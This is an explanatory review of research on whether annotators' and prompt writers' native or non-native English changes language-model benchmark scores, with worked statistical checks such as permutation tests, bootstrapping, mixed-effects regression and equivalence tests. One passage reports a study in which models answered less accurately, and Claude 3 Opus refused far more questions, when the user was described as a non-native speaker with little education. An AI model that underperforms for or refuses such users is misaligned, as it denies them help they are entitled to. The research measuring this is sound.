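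Salminen and colleagues' comparison by country cannot separate language from culture, since raters from different countries usually differ in both. A more direct test would be to recruit, through one platform, native and non-native speakers who grew up in the same multilingual city, such as Singapore, and measure their English proficiency. If the non-native speakers still flagged fewer attacks, and the gap shrank among those with better English, language would be the likely cause. If the gap appeared only between countries, cultural norms or differences in recruitment would be more likely causes.

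## Does it matter who writes the test prompts?

Annotators sometimes write the test prompts, the texts that a model has to respond to. When the writers are fluent, their first language seems to make little difference to a model's accuracy on tasks with a right answer. On these tasks, the main study found gaps of about one percentage point or less in favour of native speakers, while its only subjective task showed larger gaps in favour of non-native speakers. Later tests found much bigger drops when prompts were rewritten to imitate weaker English, but the rewriting probably spoiled some of the questions.

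### Writing to fit an answer

In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 "annotations" from 124 people, which are prompts rather than labels. Each writer saw a task, a question with a blank in it and the answer the model should give, and filled in the blank to make that answer correct.

In one task, the model reads an impractical statement, such as "We eat many people", and picks the best of three reasons why it makes no sense. The writers had to supply the three reasons and make option C the best one.

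| | Native speaker's prompt | Non-native speaker's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is physically impossible to eat people. | We are not hungry. |
| B | We only eat one person, not many. | People can't be eaten. |
| C | Humans do not eat other humans as that would be cannibalism. | Eating people is a crime. |
| GPT-4o's answer | C (right) | B (wrong) |

Reusens and colleagues argue that both prompts convey the same message, and that "People can't be eaten" is a direct translation from the writer's first language. But "can't" may mean "it is impossible" or "it is not allowed". If it means "it is not allowed", B is about as good a reason as C. The native speaker's wrong options are easier to rule out, so the non-native speaker may have written a harder question.

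Reusens and colleagues fixed the answer and had each person write a different text, whereas a labelling study gives everyone the same text and compares their answers. The study's results therefore show how models respond to the writers' English, but not whether native and non-native speakers would label anything differently. Reusens and colleagues did not calculate agreement between the writers, because the writers produced no labels to compare.

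Other researchers could still run a labelling study by giving the finished questions to native and non-native readers and comparing their answers. This would also show whether people choose B as often as GPT-4o did.

### Ten tasks and 124 writers

Reusens and colleagues took 100 items from each of ten existing datasets. They treat the first five tasks in the table as objective and the food reviews as subjective. In the last four tasks, the model writes its own text.

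| Dataset | What the model does | What the writer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AbductiveNLI | Picks the more plausible middle of a story | One of the two middles |
| Timetravel | Picks a story's missing second sentence | One of the two options |
| McTaco | Decides whether a sentence explicitly answers a question | The question |
| TweetQA | Decides whether an answer about a tweet is right | The question |
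| Commonsense | Picks the reason why a statement makes no sense | The three reasons |
| Amazon food reviews | Guesses a rating from 1 to 5 | The review |
| Story Cloze | Writes the end of a story | A sentence of the story |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Writes a news article from a summary | The summary |
| CODA-19 | Writes a paragraph of a research paper | The paper's title |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a sentence | The sentence |

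The researchers recruited the writers directly and paid them at least €12.11 an hour. Writers reported their first language, their level of English and how often they used it. English was a first language for 38 of them, ten of whom also listed another. Among the non-native speakers, the most common first languages were Dutch (23 people) and Chinese (11).

Most of the writers in the study by Reusens and colleagues rated their own English at C1 or C2. With so few writers below C1, the study could easily miss an effect of proficiency, a question the researchers leave to future work. They compare writers by native status, not by how often those writers use English.

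They also distinguish "Western native" speakers, who learned English from native speakers from countries such as Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. By this definition, someone who grew up in Hong Kong and learned English from a Canadian parent is a Western native speaker. In the 2024 version of the paper, everyone else counts as "not Western native", which puts a native speaker from India in the same group as a Dutch person who learned English at school.

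The researchers checked every prompt by hand. They rejected prompts that were off topic, gave away the answer, broke the required format or showed that the writer had misunderstood the task. One food review failed because it included the phrase "5 stars from me".

On average, 83% of the prompts from people whose only first language was English were accepted, compared with 80% for Dutch speakers, 77% for Spanish speakers and 94% for the four French speakers. So native speakers were not clearly better at writing usable prompts, but they were faster, taking about two minutes per item compared with more than three for non-native speakers.

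These checks make the comparison fairer, but they may also hide some of the effect of poor English. Before testing any model, the researchers removed prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task, and those prompts would probably have lowered the models' accuracy.

### Small gaps in one direction, larger ones in the other

Reusens and colleagues tested 2024 versions of five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, and Alibaba's small Qwen1.5 7B. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered correctly.

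| Model | Objective, native | Objective, non-native | Food reviews, native | Food reviews, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

On the objective tasks, the gap was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen, though Sonnet's gap is too small to appear in the table.

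If each task had about the same number of prompts, the objective results are based on roughly 2,100 native and 4,100 non-native prompts. Chance alone would typically move the gap by 0.6 to 1 percentage point, depending on the model. For food reviews, the figure is about 2.4 points, so GPT-4o's seven-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. These estimates treat every prompt as independent, but prompts by the same person probably resemble each other, which makes the results less certain. The native and non-native groups were also unevenly spread over the sets of items.

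In the version published in December 2025, Reusens and colleagues split the writers into Western native, other native and non-native speakers. Averaged over the models, accuracy on the objective tasks was highest for Western native speakers and about the same for the other two groups. Both GPT models did slightly better with prompts from non-native speakers than with prompts from other native speakers. If this pattern is real, writing the kind of English common in Britain or North America helps, and having spoken English since childhood is not enough.

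On the four tasks where the model writes a text, the result depended on the scoring. The 2024 version scored each answer by how closely it matched the same model's answer to the original dataset's prompt, and non-native speakers' prompts did significantly better. But compared with native speakers, non-native speakers tended to stay closer to the original sentence when paraphrasing, so the answers to their prompts naturally matched more closely. In the 2025 version, another language model rated the answers for fluency, coherence and relevance, and non-native speakers' prompts no longer had a clear advantage.

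### The missing fifth star

For the food reviews, writers were given a rating, such as four stars, and wrote a review to match. Reusens and colleagues found that models often rated native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended. When GPT-4o predicted the wrong rating, its prediction was too high about 50% of the time for non-native speakers, 60% for native speakers and 70% for Western native speakers. The researchers see this as a sign of cultural differences.

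In their example, both writers had to write a four-star review. The native speaker wrote that a package of mixed vegetables was a quick addition to a meal and had not disappointed, and GPT-4o predicted five stars. The non-native speaker praised the quality and flavour but complained about the price, and GPT-4o correctly predicted four.

A human reader might well have guessed five stars for the vegetables too, because the review gives no reason to take off a star. The native speakers may have left out such reasons more often, in which case the models did not misread their reviews. Or they may have used understatement that another native speaker would recognise as four-star praise. Asking people from both groups to guess the ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

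One task on food reviews cannot show how models respond to native and non-native writing on subjective tasks in general. This task also differs from most subjective labelling because each review has a known answer, the rating that its writer received.

### Telling the model who wrote the prompt

Reusens and colleagues also instructed the models to respond as if the writer were a native or a non-native speaker, which did not always match the writer's real status.

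| Accuracy on objective tasks | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Native writer, described as native | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Native writer, described as non-native | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Non-native writer, described as native | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Non-native writer, described as non-native | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Who had written the prompt hardly affected Sonnet's accuracy, which depended almost entirely on the description. Reusens and colleagues call this anchoring, after the human tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received, and see it as evidence of a deeply embedded bias.

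The lower scores partly reflect answers in the wrong form, and not necessarily a failure to understand the question. When the instruction mentioned a non-native speaker, Sonnet gave 668 answers in Spanish and 25 in French, whatever the writer's first language was. Haiku, whose accuracy fell by much less, tended to explain why one option was better than another. Explaining more is a reasonable response to that instruction, but the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it mentioned both options.

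Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested the effect of stated native-speaker status more cleanly by putting a short biography of an invented or real user before multiple-choice questions and leaving the questions unchanged. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users described as non-native than with no biography. The evidence was weaker on science questions, where GPT-4 showed no significant drop.

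Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a non-native speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024, although MIT News described them as state of the art when it covered the study in February 2026.

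Most test questions don't state the writer's background, so this effect would enter a benchmark only if the model inferred it from the wording. That may be rare when the writers are fluent. When Reusens and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess whether prompts came from native speakers, it correctly identified only 436 of the 8,255 non-native prompts, although many of its other answers were undecided rather than wrong.

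### Learner English made by software

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Most later tests use software to turn standard English into a dialect or learners' English. This lets researchers compare two versions of the same question, provided the rewriting keeps the meaning.

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote six benchmarks in 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of learner English. The learner versions combined ten first languages with two proficiency levels, A and B. They left out level C because it is close to native English, so their test covers the weaker writers who were scarce in Reusens and colleagues' study.

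Across seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, dialects lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points on knowledge questions and 4.7 on reasoning questions. Learner English lowered it by 10.9 and 22.6 points, respectively. If those figures were right, writing at level A or B would affect accuracy far more than being a fluent non-native speaker.

But the scores on one benchmark, WinoGrande, suggest that the rewriting damaged some questions. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so guessing gives about 50%. On the learner versions, all seven models averaged below 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6% at level A. Harder English alone should lower scores only to about 50%. The rewriting may have removed or reversed the clue that decides the answer, or the models may have stopped choosing either option.

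The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are also suspicious. Six of the seven models scored between 91.1% and 96.4% on the original problems, but between 74.9% and 76.7% at level A and between 78.4% and 79.8% at level B. The most likely reason models of different ability scored so similarly at each level is that roughly a fifth of the problems had become unsolvable.

One rewritten problem begins "Joe has twice many car Robert". A patient reader can still work that out, but a few more cuts like that could hide how the numbers are related, and an item could go through several rewrites in a row. Lee and colleagues used another model to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, but people who checked 200 of the accepted rewrites found that about one in six had changed it.

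The smaller drops for dialects are more believable, though WinoGrande inflates them too. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, o4-mini's score fell only from 89.3% to 87.3%.

Other dialect studies report larger effects. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), converting MMLU questions into African American English lowered accuracy by an average of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities, but only slightly on another benchmark. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2B scored 7 to 20 percentage points lower on MMLU in Singaporean and African American English.

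The second set of figures covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, which exaggerates the drop. A model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, and many of those correct guesses will change after any rewording. A fair comparison would include a second standard English version of each question, to show how much accuracy falls when the wording changes but the dialect does not. These studies are also weak evidence about native status, since many speakers of African American English learn it as their first variety.

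*DialectLLM* (2026) tests newer models on a different ability, identifying and producing dialects of English. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.70 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B about 0.33. The paper argues that a model cannot reliably understand a request if it cannot tell which English the user speaks, but this does not follow. GPT-4o rarely recognised Reusens and colleagues' non-native writers as non-native, yet it answered 93% of their objective prompts correctly.

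### Does better English get better answers?

The most recent test, in *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), covers everyday requests, such as editing a text or writing a story. The researchers had a model translate each of a set of real Chinese prompts into English of varying quality. They set the levels of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting) separately, each on a scale from 1 to 4. They then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

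The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes from the prompts into their answers. But answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt. Going from the lowest to the highest level on one aspect would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

The prompt's content and mechanics mattered most to answer quality. Content covers how relevant and well developed the ideas are, which depends only partly on the writer's English. A vague request can get a worse answer even if a native speaker wrote it. Grammar had a smaller effect, and when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, the prompts with better grammar tended to get slightly worse answers.

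A language model judged the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with the average of two human raters' scores. The judge also saw a good translation of the original request. If the answering model had received a poor translation that lost a detail, the judge could penalise its answer for ignoring that detail. Zhou and colleagues found little link between the quality of the English and how well a translation kept the meaning, so lost details probably explain only part of the effect.

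The prompts also imitate weak English instead of coming from people who write it. A real learner may avoid a difficult word, ask a shorter question or paste in a sentence from a dictionary. Learners themselves are the safest source of prompts for a test meant to predict how well a model serves them, with human readers checking that each question still has the intended answer.

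## How can you check that a group difference is not caused by different items?

Suppose native and non-native annotators are equally good at a task. Both groups get 90% of easy items and 60% of hard items right. But 80% of the native speakers' items are easy, compared with 50% of the non-native speakers' items. Their total scores are:

- native speakers: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 84%
- non-native speakers: (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 75%

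The difference in items causes the whole nine-point gap. If researchers recalculate both groups' scores for the same mix, such as half easy and half hard items, both score 75%.

An uneven mix of items can also hide a real gap. If non-native speakers scored five points lower on both easy and hard items but got two easy items for every hard one, they would score 75% overall, the same as native speakers who got equal numbers of each.

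### Ten uneven sets of prompts

The prompt-writing study by Reusens and colleagues has this kind of imbalance. They divided their questions into ten sets, each with its own group of writers. In one set, 3 of the 13 writers were native speakers, and in another, 6 of 11 were. They report accuracy as averages over all the sets.

Some people wrote for more than one set. Counting each person once per set, the ten sets had 52 native and 105 non-native writers. If everyone wrote the same number of prompts per set, the set with six native speakers supplied 11.5% of the native prompts but 4.8% of the non-native ones. If models scored ten points higher on that set than on the others, this alone would raise the native average by about 0.7 points relative to the non-native average.

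The gaps on objective tasks were about one point or less. To produce a one-point gap, the sets with more than their share of native writers would have to be about eight points easier than the rest. That would be a large difference if the researchers divided the questions at random, so the imbalance probably explains only part of the gap. It does not plausibly explain GPT-4o's seven-point advantage for non-native writers on food reviews, because those same sets would have to be about 55 points harder than the rest.

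Researchers can check whether different items caused a group difference if they know who labelled which item, but publications often leave this out. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations of systems that summarise text. Only 26 fully described how the researchers had distributed the items among annotators.

### Compare the groups on the same items

The simplest check is to discard every item that only one group labelled and recalculate the gap. All ten of Reusens and colleagues' sets had writers from both groups, so this check would remove little data.

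This check fails if the groups labelled the shared items in different proportions. In this invented example, both groups labelled both comments:

| "Attack" labels | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh comment | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Mild comment | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Total | 7 of 12 (58%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

The groups judged each comment the same way, but native speakers gave most of their labels to the harsh comment. Al Kuwatly and colleagues avoided this problem in the Wikipedia data by using six labels from each group for every comment.

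The items that both groups labelled may also be unusual. If a platform sends extra annotators to disputed comments, these shared items will be more disputed than the rest.

Sometimes the groups share no items. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), which examines how misleading images affect human and automatic judgements, has two trios of annotators who labelled different items. The paper reports the trios separately and never pools them.

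A better check is to compare the groups within each item. Researchers subtract the non-native rate from the native rate for each comment, then average the differences. In the table, both differences are zero, so the false gap disappears.

This average can be noisy because it gives every comment equal weight, even if one has twenty labels and another has only one from each group. With one label from each group, the difference can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. The average can also hide a large gap on some comments, for example if non-native speakers miss attacks that use idioms but judge plain comments as native speakers do. Researchers should therefore also look at the difference for each comment.

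### Give both groups the same mix

When the groups share few items, researchers can sort the items into types, calculate each group's score for each type, and average those scores using the same weights for both groups. This removed the nine-point gap in the opening example.

The weights matter if the gap between groups differs by item type. Suppose both groups score 90% on easy items, but on hard items native speakers score 70% and non-native speakers 60%. The overall gap is five points on a test where half the items are easy and two points on a test where 80% are.

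Reweighting corrects only for differences that the types capture. If native speakers' "easy" reviews contained less slang than non-native speakers' "easy" reviews, part of the false gap would remain. The types also must not depend on the answers being compared. If researchers call an item "hard" because non-native speakers got it wrong, reweighting may erase a real difference.

Small groups are another problem. In the set with three native writers, one unusual person could shift the native score a lot, and reweighting may increase that person's influence.

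Researchers can then leave out one set at a time and recalculate the gap. With Reusens and colleagues' data, this would give ten new estimates. If the gap stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 points, no single set would account for it. If it fell to 0.1 without one particular set, researchers would need to examine that set closely. But this check can miss a slight imbalance spread over many sets, because removing any one of them barely changes the gap.

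### Shuffle and resample the annotators

Even when the groups label the same items, a gap may come from which people happened to be in each group. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large. Researchers keep each annotator's labels unchanged, randomly reassign the "native" and "non-native" tags among the annotators, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

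*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses permutation tests to check whether members of a demographic group agree more with each other than with other annotators. Labels by the same person are related, and so are labels for the same item, but common significance tests assume that labels are independent. Permutation tests shuffle the annotators' demographic tags, which leaves those relationships intact.

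If the items came in sets, researchers should shuffle the "native" tags only within each set. The set with 3 native speakers among 13 writers always keeps three "native" tags, which can be assigned to the writers in 286 ways. Someone who worked on several sets needs the same tag in all of them, so it is safest to swap tags only between people who worked on the same sets.

A permutation test cannot give a very small p-value when there are few annotators. With three native and three non-native annotators, there are only 20 ways to assign the native and non-native tags. Even if every native speaker flagged more comments than every non-native speaker, the one-sided p-value would be 1 in 20, or 0.05.

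The test also cannot show why the groups differ, because country and education are usually correlated with the tag. If researchers test many traits, some will probably look important by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore report which results are significant both with and without a correction for multiple tests.

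Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how large the gap might be. They draw annotators at random from each group, with replacement, so the same person can appear more than once. They draw items in the same way, calculate the gap, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results gives a rough interval for the gap.

Drawing whole annotators, with all their labels on the chosen items, is important because a strict annotator is strict across many items. Drawing annotators separately for each item ignores this and makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and checked how clearly 5,000 labels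 could separate them on accuracy. The p-value was 0.045 when they drew whole annotators, but 0.019 when they drew annotators separately for each conversation.

Batches have a similar effect. In another dataset, the same people labelled social media comments in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues kept the batches together, the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

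A bootstrap cannot compensate for recruiting too few annotators. If a study has three native speakers, every resample is drawn from those three, and 78% of resamples include at least one of them more than once. The resulting interval will usually be too narrow.

### A regression with a baseline for every annotator and item

A regression can combine several of these checks and include English level. For attack labels, researchers could use:

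log-odds of "attack" = β₀ + (β₁ × native) + (β₂ × level) + aⱼ + tᵢ

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that annotator j calls comment i an attack. For a task with right answers, p would be the probability of a correct label. The other terms are:

- **β₀** is the starting point, which is the log-odds for a typical non-native annotator at the reference level of English and a typical comment.
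- **β₁** is the difference between native and non-native annotators at the same level of English. "Native" is 1 for native speakers and 0 for everyone else.
- **β₂** is the change for each additional step in English level.
- **aⱼ** is a random intercept for the annotator, which allows one person to call more comments attacks than another person with the same background and level.
- **tᵢ** is a random intercept for the comment, which allows some comments to attract more "attack" labels from everyone.

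The intercepts are called random because the model treats the annotators and comments as samples from larger populations and estimates how much their baselines vary.

The attack rates in the Wikipedia data (19.95% for native speakers, 14.40% for non-native speakers) give a β₁ of about 0.39 in a model with no other terms. If β₁ shrank towards zero when researchers added the comment term, the gap would probably be due in large part to the two groups rating different comments. If it shrank only when they added the level term, the gap would have more to do with proficiency than with native status.

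A statistical model can reasonably leave out proficiency level. It then estimates the whole difference between the groups, including any part that comes from native speakers' better English. That estimate is more useful for predicting what would happen if one group replaced the other.

To separate β₁ from β₂, researchers need a range of English levels within each group, all measured with the same test. If they assign every native speaker the highest level, they can compare the groups directly only at that level. The data from Riedler and colleagues would also be unsuitable, because the annotators all called themselves good readers and even their self-ratings for writing ranged only from 4 to 6 out of 6.

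The comment term may not remove the whole effect of an uneven mix of comments. The model assumes that comments' baselines are unrelated to who labelled them, and it pulls the baselines of comments with few labels towards the average. If native speakers tended to get harsher comments, β₁ could include some of the effect of that harshness. Researchers can avoid this by giving each comment its own ordinary coefficient instead of a random intercept, so that the model compares only annotators who labelled the same comment.

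The formula also assumes that the native–non-native gap, measured in log-odds, is the same for every comment. If idioms cause most of the gap, researchers can add a random slope, which lets the gap vary between comments. Steen and Markert used random slopes in a similar model of human ratings of summaries. Their model let annotators differ both in how harsh they were and in which summarising system they preferred.

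Steen and Markert also simulated ratings of equally good systems and analysed them with common tests that ignore such differences. Those tests found differences between the systems up to eight times as often as they should have. The problem was worse when a few annotators gave all the ratings.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes an alternative, the Rasch model, which separately estimates how hateful each comment is and each annotator's threshold for calling a comment hateful. Researchers could then compare native and non-native speakers' thresholds, even if they had labelled somewhat different comments. But the model gives each annotator a single threshold, so it would fit poorly if non-native speakers misjudged only the comments with idioms.

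### Four datasets of harmful language

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. It analyses ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive comments in four English datasets, using regressions with random intercepts for annotators and items. The predictors included annotators' traits, features of the text such as the number of hateful words, and combinations of the two.

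With so many predictors, some would look important by chance, so the researchers used a method that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect as "surviving" if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. This interval is the range that contains the true value with 90% probability, according to the model.

| Dataset | Comments | Annotators | Labels | Annotator characteristics that survived on their own |
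|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 3,556 | 1,385 | 17,693 | None |
| D3CODE | 4,402 | 4,309 | 139,379 | Concern about protecting others from harm (in both halves of the annotators) |
| CTDP | 97,489 | 10,958 | 221,087 | Two opinions about the comment itself (in all three subsets) |

The result for POPQUORN contradicts the original analysis of the dataset, which found that annotators' traits mattered. Maurer and colleagues repeated that analysis with a random intercept for each comment but none for annotators, and 14 of the 16 coefficients for gender, race, age and education were significant. When they added a random intercept for each annotator, none of the 16 was significant.

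The estimates hardly changed. Annotators aged 25 to 29, for example, rated comments 0.30 points lower than the reference age group in both versions. But the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.159, and the p-value from far below 0.001 to 0.064. The first version counted each person's roughly 50 labels as separate evidence about that person's age group. The second version shows that a few lenient individuals could have produced the difference.

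This does not prove that age has no effect on offensiveness ratings. The method is also deliberately cautious because it pulls effects towards zero, and the effect of an annotator's traits can depend on the text. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. A gap between native and non-native speakers that appears only for certain comments could likewise fail to show up in the overall averages.

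In the analysis of Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues inspected the data and found that such comments happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. The apparent difference was a clear artefact of which comments each group rated, and it appeared even though the regression had a baseline for every comment. Something similar could happen with language background if, for instance, Indian annotators got most of the comments that mixed English with Hindi.

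Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves with similar traits. Both halves had labelled the same comments under the same instructions, but only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. For example, a difference between Egyptian and American annotators in how they reacted to abusive words survived in only one half.

This instability is worrying, but it may be less serious than it looks. An effect that is barely statistically significant in one half and just misses significance in the other can be almost the same size in both. To show that the halves differed, the researchers would have to compare the estimates directly.

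For CTDP, they analysed three random subsets of the data, each with different comments and annotators. Only two annotator characteristics showed an effect on their own in all three: whether the annotator was fine seeing the comment and whether they thought a site should remove it. These are closer to additional ratings of the comment than to personal traits. No demographic trait, such as age or gender, showed an effect on its own in all three.

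Maurer and colleagues do not list English proficiency or first language among the traits. They list country of residence for D3CODE, but that cannot substitute for either. Their results are therefore no evidence that proficiency is unimportant, but they are a good reason to distrust any language effect that comes from a single batch of items or from a model without a term for annotators.

### Why more labels cannot replace more people

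A new label from the same annotator gives more information about that annotator, but little about native or non-native speakers in general.

Suppose people's personal rates of choosing "attack" have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and individual labels vary around each person's rate with a standard deviation of 40 points. If two equally large groups label the same comments, the standard error of the gap between them is:

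√(2 × 10² ÷ people per group + 2 × 40² ÷ labels per group)

| People per group | Labels per person | Labels per group | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |

Spreading the original number of labels over ten times as many people halves the error, while collecting ten times as many labels from the same people barely reduces it.

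The POPQUORN results show the same thing in real data. Adding the annotator term made the standard errors about 3.5 times as large. The dataset's 13,000 labels therefore gave only about as much information for comparing groups as 1,000 independent labels would.

For the benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Each annotator rated every output, for a total of 6,960 ratings, so they all judged the same items. In a conventional analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated each annotator as one observation, none did.

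The ranking also depended heavily on who was on the panel. Claude 3 Haiku came first when one annotator was removed and last when another was. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that they would need 27 annotators to rank the models reliably with the same sentences, and that with only three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough.

Comparing native with non-native annotators is harder than comparing models in one respect, because each annotator belongs to only one group and a harsh annotator affects only that group's labels. By contrast, each of the Bangla speakers rated all eight models, so a generally harsh rater lowered every model's score.

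Studies of other kinds of data support the same conclusion. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concludes that many human evaluations of language systems are too small to detect the differences they look for, and especially recommends having more workers rate each item. *How Many Participants?* used simulations based on people's reaction times to spoken words and found large gains from raising the number of participants from about 10 to 30, even when the total number of trials stayed the same.

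### When is a gap small enough to ignore?

A study can miss a real difference between two groups because it has too few people or their labels vary too much. Researchers still often treat a non-significant gap as proof that the groups are the same, as Oprea and Magdy did for sarcasm labels made with context.

In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, annotators' agreement did not differ significantly between items with misleading images and items with accurate ones. But in one trio, the data were also compatible with a difference twice as large as the estimate, so the paper rightly calls the comparison unresolved.

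An equivalence test can show that a gap is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version, called two one-sided tests. Researchers choose the largest gap they would be willing to ignore, such as three percentage points in either direction. They then calculate:

- lower test: (observed gap + 3) ÷ standard error
- upper test: (observed gap − 3) ÷ standard error

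At the usual 5% significance level and with large groups, the first result must be above about 1.65 and the second below about −1.65. If both are, the researchers can rule out a gap of three points or more in either direction. They get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

Suppose native speakers flag comments at a rate one percentage point higher than non-native speakers do. Suppose also that each person has labelled ten comments, and that people vary as much as in the previous example.

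| Annotators per group | Standard error | Lower test | Upper test | 90% interval for the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.28 | 1.75 | −0.88 | −2.8 to 4.8 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 1.14 | 3.51 | −1.75 | −0.9 to 2.9 | Equivalent within 3 points |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either study, but only the larger one supports the claim that the groups label alike.

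A gap can also be statistically significant but small enough to ignore. With many thousands of annotators, researchers might find that native speakers flag half a percentage point more of the comments, and be confident that the true difference is above zero but below three points.

The three-point limit is a judgement. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) states that no universal rule exists and that the limit depends on the consequences of acting on the result. For labels used to score models, a sensible limit is the largest shift that would leave the conclusions about the models unchanged. Researchers should choose the limit before they see the results, because otherwise they can widen it until the test succeeds.

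Ruling out smaller differences requires more people. According to Lakens, even if the true difference is zero, a study needs 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation, and 429 per group for a fifth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation here is how much annotators' average labels vary from person to person. Yoo and colleagues' comparison had three native speakers per language, far too few to rule out differences of these sizes.

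Treating labels as independent is especially risky in an equivalence test because it can make the interval too narrow. Suppose each group has only ten people, each person labels 1,000 comments, and the observed gap is again one point. If researchers treat all 20,000 labels as independent, the 90% interval runs from about 0 to 2 points, and the groups appear equivalent. If they treat each person as one observation, the interval runs from −6.8 to 8.8 points, which is too wide to show equivalence.

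## How much can annotators' language background change a model's score?

Annotators' language background can change a model's score by several percentage points. A consistent difference between native and non-native speakers' labels can also change which model ranks first, whereas errors spread evenly over the items shrink the gaps between models but keep their order. Two studies scored the same systems against both groups' labels, and the order barely changed in either.

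### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose a task has two possible labels and a model picks the right one with probability a. The gold label is wrong with probability e, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. The model then matches the gold label in two cases: when both are right, and when both are wrong. (With only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same.) Its measured accuracy is therefore:

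a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 15% of the gold labels are wrong, two good models would get these scores:

| True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80.75% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 76.5% | 1.5% | 78.0% |

The models appear 3.5 points apart instead of 5, in the same order. This kind of error multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels (0.15 here, which gives 0.7). The order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. A perfect model would score 85%.

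In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, native speakers' majority votes on English sentiment were wrong on 12 of 120 items, compared with 23 for learners with dictionaries. If those errors were random, a true gap of 5 points between two models would appear as 4.0 points on the native speakers' labels and 3.1 on the learners'.

Smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance. If both models answer the same items, a test needs about twice as many items to detect a 3.5-point gap as reliably as a 5-point gap, because (5 ÷ 3.5)² is about 2. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) derived a general rule for how many noisily labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be "surprisingly low" at realistic error rates.

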